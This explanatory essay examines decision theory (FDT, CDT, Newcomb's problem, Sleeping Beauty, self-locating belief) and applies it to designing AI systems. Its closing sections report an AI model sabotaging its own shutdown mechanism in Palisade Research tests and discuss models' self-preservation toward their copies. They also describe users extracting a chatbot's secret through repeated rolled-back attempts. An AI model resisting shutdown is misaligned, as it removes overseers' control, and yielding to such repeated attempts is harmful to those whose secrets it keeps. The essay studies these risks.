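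His correspondent objects that someone who cares only about her own life from now on should do whatever is best for her given what she has learned. Soares answers that even she should commit now to following FDT in all problems that begin in the future. This answer doesn't cover Conitzer's case, which began in the past. Soares grants that no argument could persuade a true follower of CDT about such problems, but he thinks her view leaves her worse off. In his example, a researcher who has read an AI's source code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. An AI that follows CDT would pay, so he releases the virus, but one that follows FDT would refuse, so he doesn't. In Conitzer's example, the same disposition to follow FDT leads the agent to commit extortion.

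The reply also depends heavily on the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the predictor errs with probability e. An agent prepared to carry out the disaster then gains $100 with probability 1 − e and loses $1,000 with probability e, while a harmless agent gains $100 with probability e. The threat has the higher ex ante payoff if e is below 1/12. If the agent also counts a $1,000 loss to each of a million other people, e has to be below about one in ten million. A designer would therefore have to be extremely confident in other people's predictors, or indifferent to other people's losses, to want a system that carries out such threats.

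In a similar case in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post, you can see a live bomb in the left-hand box. The predictor put it there because it expected you to choose the other box, and it errs once in a trillion trillion times. FDT still recommends the left-hand box. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, many members of the online rationalist community take FDT very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not. One philosopher refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended letting them revise it, but he thinks their account is wrong and explains why in *On Functional Decision Theory*. On the technical side, Soares concedes that nobody has a general method for working out what would follow if a procedure gave an output that it doesn't give.

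### From which point of view is a policy best?

"Ex ante" must refer to some earlier time, and in Beauty's case the obvious one is Sunday. In other cases, the choice of time affects the answer. If Newcomb's predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent who commits at any later time will still commit to taking both boxes, because the prediction is already fixed.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) judges a decision theory by a different standard, which is how well a population would do if everyone in it had to follow that theory. It proposes a new theory, personal decision theory, and shows that it is optimal by this standard under certain assumptions. Jesse Clifton and a co-author are sceptical of such standards in general. They argue that principles requiring an agent's procedures to "perform well" give little guidance about what to believe or do.

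Even a designer with a clear standard may not be able to choose the policy directly. In complex environments, Conitzer prefers to keep beliefs separate from decisions, partly because AI researchers already have many tools for each task. Suppose a car has 20 sensors, each of which reports yes or no, and must decide whether to brake. There are about a million possible sets of readings, so there are about 2 to the power of a million policies that don't randomise. A program that first estimates the probability of a collision needs to consider only the readings it receives, and its designer can later change the payoffs without rebuilding the estimate. Conitzer thinks existing tools such as Bayesian networks, which break a large probability problem into small connected parts, should extend to self-locating beliefs, though researchers would have to work out how.

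### Believing that one may be a simulation

Conitzer is also among those who have looked for beliefs that would lead an agent to the best policy without giving up CDT. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent. An agent in front of the boxes then can't tell whether it is the real one. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in. If it is real, taking one box only forfeits $1,000. With a credence of 1/2 in each, taking one box is better by

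(1/2 × 1,000,000) − (1/2 × 1,000) = $499,500

This works only if the simulated agent wants the real one to be rich. A simulation that cared only about itself would have no reason to leave the $1,000, so the question of whose payoffs count arises here too.

A person might also object that she knows she isn't the simulation, because she is conscious and it isn't. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer, suggests that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act exactly as it does, even a forecast made without a simulation. Someone who believes in a privileged self is unlikely to accept this.

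Halfers and thirders disagree again when the predictor is less accurate. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, filling the opaque box at random after Heads and simulating the agent and acting on the result after Tails. It is then right 75 per cent of the time. The agent makes one choice after Heads and two after Tails. A thirder agent has credence 1/3 that it is in a simulation, and a halfer agent has credence 1/4. With the usual amounts, both take one box. If the transparent box instead holds $400,000, taking one box is still the better policy, averaging $750,000 against $650,000 for taking both.

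Thirder: (1/3 × 1,000,000) − (2/3 × 400,000) = $66,667

Halfer: (1/4 × 1,000,000) − (3/4 × 400,000) = −$50,000

The thirder takes one box, but the halfer takes both and does worse.

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends to agents who resemble each other without being copies. In their main example, the twins Dorothea and Theodora each decide whether to testify against the other after a bank robbery. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea's payoff is 3 if both cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora does, and 0 if only Dorothea does. Dorothea thinks that if she stays silent with probability p, Theodora will stay silent on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

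This formula can be interpreted as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea's choice is then made in seven places, six of them inside Theodora, so a thirder's credence that she is really Dorothea is 1/7. Three policies are stable for a Dorothea who has these beliefs and follows CDT.

| Probability of cooperating | Dorothea's average payoff |
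|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last of these is the best possible policy, and 0.36 is the worst. The new beliefs therefore allow a CDT agent to choose the best policy, but they don't lead it to do so.

The same construction is exact only for certain polynomial formulas. For other smooth relationships, Cooper and colleagues use a rule that weights each place where another agent decides by how strongly that agent's behaviour responds to small changes in one's own. The best policy is always stable under this rule. In a second version of the example, Dorothea should always cooperate, and the rule can give her a credence of 1/6 that she is Dorothea and 5/6 that she is Theodora. With these credences, cooperating seems better to her by 1/6.

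These numbers are hard to regard as beliefs about where one is, because many different sets of them work equally well. Suppose Newcomb's predictor runs 99 simulations and acts on one chosen at random. The agent should then be 99 per cent confident that it is in a simulation, but its choice there has only a 1 in 99 chance of mattering. Taking one box is still better, now by $9,990. If the simulations are only a way of modelling the predictor, nothing determines whether the credence should be 50 or 99 per cent.

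The approach can fail when a small change in the agent's policy makes another agent's behaviour jump. For example, a predictor might fill the box only if the agent is at least 90 per cent likely to take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with such jumps, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy stable under CDT. They count beliefs as reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, believes that its choice affects what that copy does, and gives no credence to situations that can't occur.

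CDT also has trouble with predictors when the agent can't randomise, as Conitzer shows in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*. The agent is offered two boxes and may open one for $1. A predictor with 75 per cent accuracy has put $3 into each box that it expected the agent not to choose. The agent must give at least one box a 1/2 chance or better of holding $3, so under CDT it opens a box, and it loses 25 cents on average. A day earlier, it would have paid 20 cents to avoid the offer. A designer who chose the policy directly would tell the agent to leave both boxes shut.

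### A Beauty who cares only about now

The policy view least helps an agent that has no stake in the policy as a whole, such as Conitzer's myopic Beauty, who cares only about the next few minutes and receives chocolate as soon as she acts. If the researchers were certain to wake her on both days but gave her chocolate only on Tuesday, she would wake up hoping it was Tuesday.

Suppose that pressing Left gives Beauty three chocolates if the coin landed Heads, and pressing Right gives her two if it landed Tails. If c is her credence in Heads, she expects 3c chocolates from Left and 2(1 − c) from Right, so she should press Left if c is above 2/5. A halfer therefore presses Left and a thirder presses Right. Beauty can't settle the choice by making a plan on Sunday, because on Sunday she doesn't care about chocolate on Monday or Tuesday. An outsider could calculate that always pressing Right brings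 more chocolate in total, while always pressing Left brings more per awakening when averaged within each experiment. But myopic Beauty only wants chocolate now, and she needs a credence about the coin to know how likely each button is to provide it.

The policy view does better when the number of awakenings is fixed. In a puzzle from Conitzer's slides, you are in a two-day lockdown and forget each day by the next. Every morning you can eat a cookie worth +1 today and −3 tomorrow, and you care only about today. Under CDT you eat it, because you can't control what you did yesterday. But if you always eat, your two days are worth 1 and −2, an average of −1/2, whereas if you never eat, both are worth 0, so never eating is the better policy on average. Halfers and thirders agree here because both assign each day a credence of 1/2. If a coin determines the number of days, someone has to decide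 how to weight them, and for an agent who cares only about today, those weights are the credences in dispute.

A designer who cares about the whole experiment can choose the total or the average. But if the designer builds a system that cares only about its present session, they can't use that choice to predict what the system will do, because its behaviour will depend on how it forms self-locating beliefs.

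### What to specify for copies and sessions

Suppose a support program runs in separate sessions. Half of all faults are simple and lead the customer to open one session, and the other half are stubborn and lead to two. In any session, the program can pay £x for a spare part that saves £1 if the fault is stubborn and nothing if it is simple. The program can't tell which kind of fault it is handling, so its situation has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, but the highest price worth paying depends on details that the designer controls.

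| What the designer specifies | Highest worthwhile price |
|---|---|
| No shared memory, and each part saves £1 | 2/3 |
| No shared memory, and a second part saves nothing more | 1/3 |
| Shared memory, a second part saves nothing more, and waiting costs nothing | 1 |

In the second row, the program orders two parts for a stubborn fault but saves £1 only once, so the expected gain is 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − 2x). In the third row, the program waits for a second session, which shows that the fault is stubborn, and then orders one part. With parts at 30p, shared memory raises the average gain per customer from 5p to 35p. A program without memory could not achieve that increase by either halfing or thirding.

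Memory and objectives need not divide in the same places. Conitzer illustrates this with self-driving cars.

| | One objective, divided data | Shared data, divided objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Between cars | Cars pursue a common goal but exchange no data | Cars exchange all data, but each acts for its owner |
| Over time | A car keeps its goal but erases its data when someone sells it | A car keeps its data but acts for its current owner |

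Calling each car a separate agent could mean either kind of division. A designer who wants the best outcome for everyone may still have good reasons to divide objectives. Conitzer cites work by Jean-François Bonnefon and others suggesting that few people would buy a car that didn't put its occupants first. If self-driving cars are safer, "selfish" ones might save more lives overall because more people would use them.

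Language models offer more places to draw the boundary of the self. *The Artificial Self* lists the trained weights, the persona, a single conversation, the model with its tools and memory, a succession of related models, and all the copies running at once. The choice of boundary affects what counts as self-preservation. A system that identifies with its weights might resist their deletion, while one that identifies with a succession of models could regard its replacement as a normal stage of life.

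The same work describes a form of imperfect recall that users can impose. A user who dislikes a chatbot's answer can often roll back the conversation and try again, using what they learned, while the chatbot has no memory of the earlier attempt. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of making the chatbot reveal a secret. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A designer who judges the chatbot's policy one conversation at a time will miss this cumulative risk. *The Artificial Self* suggests that systems in this position should rely more on fixed policies and less on justifying each refusal, because a justification gives the user information for the next attempt.

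### How AI systems treat their own identity

Designers can't assume that a system already has a settled view of where it begins and ends. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which version of Anthropic's Claude they were. Both readily answered Claude 2.0. The study also measured how strongly models associate their own names with themselves and how much they prefer those names. The preference disappeared when the researchers reached the models through an interface that left their identity unclear, and it returned when they told the models their true names. In these tests, a few words in the prompt telling a model that it was a rival were enough to make it favour the rival.

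Whether a model cares about its copies is harder to establish. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses experiments in which Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, tested whether AI models would try to prevent their own shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the prompt told it to allow a shutdown, it resisted less if the wording referred to "the machine" rather than "yourself". The researchers also tried telling it that the computer held the only copy of it. *How to Count AIs* takes the results to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The evidence is fairly weak, since mentioning the only copy may also make a shutdown seem more important or more like fiction.

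The paper notes that copies might instead have indexical goals, so that each cares only about its own success. Even copies with identical weights would then be in the position of Armstrong's selfish women. The paper's proposed legal structure, the A-corp, is meant to govern AI agents whether or not their goals are indexical, as long as the copies belong to the same A-corp.

*The Artificial Self* reports that models generally prefer coherent accounts of their identity, but that different models favour different ones. Telling a model to adopt another coherent identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. If a designer specifies the payoffs carefully but lets the prompt set the model's identity, a user may therefore change whose outcomes count.
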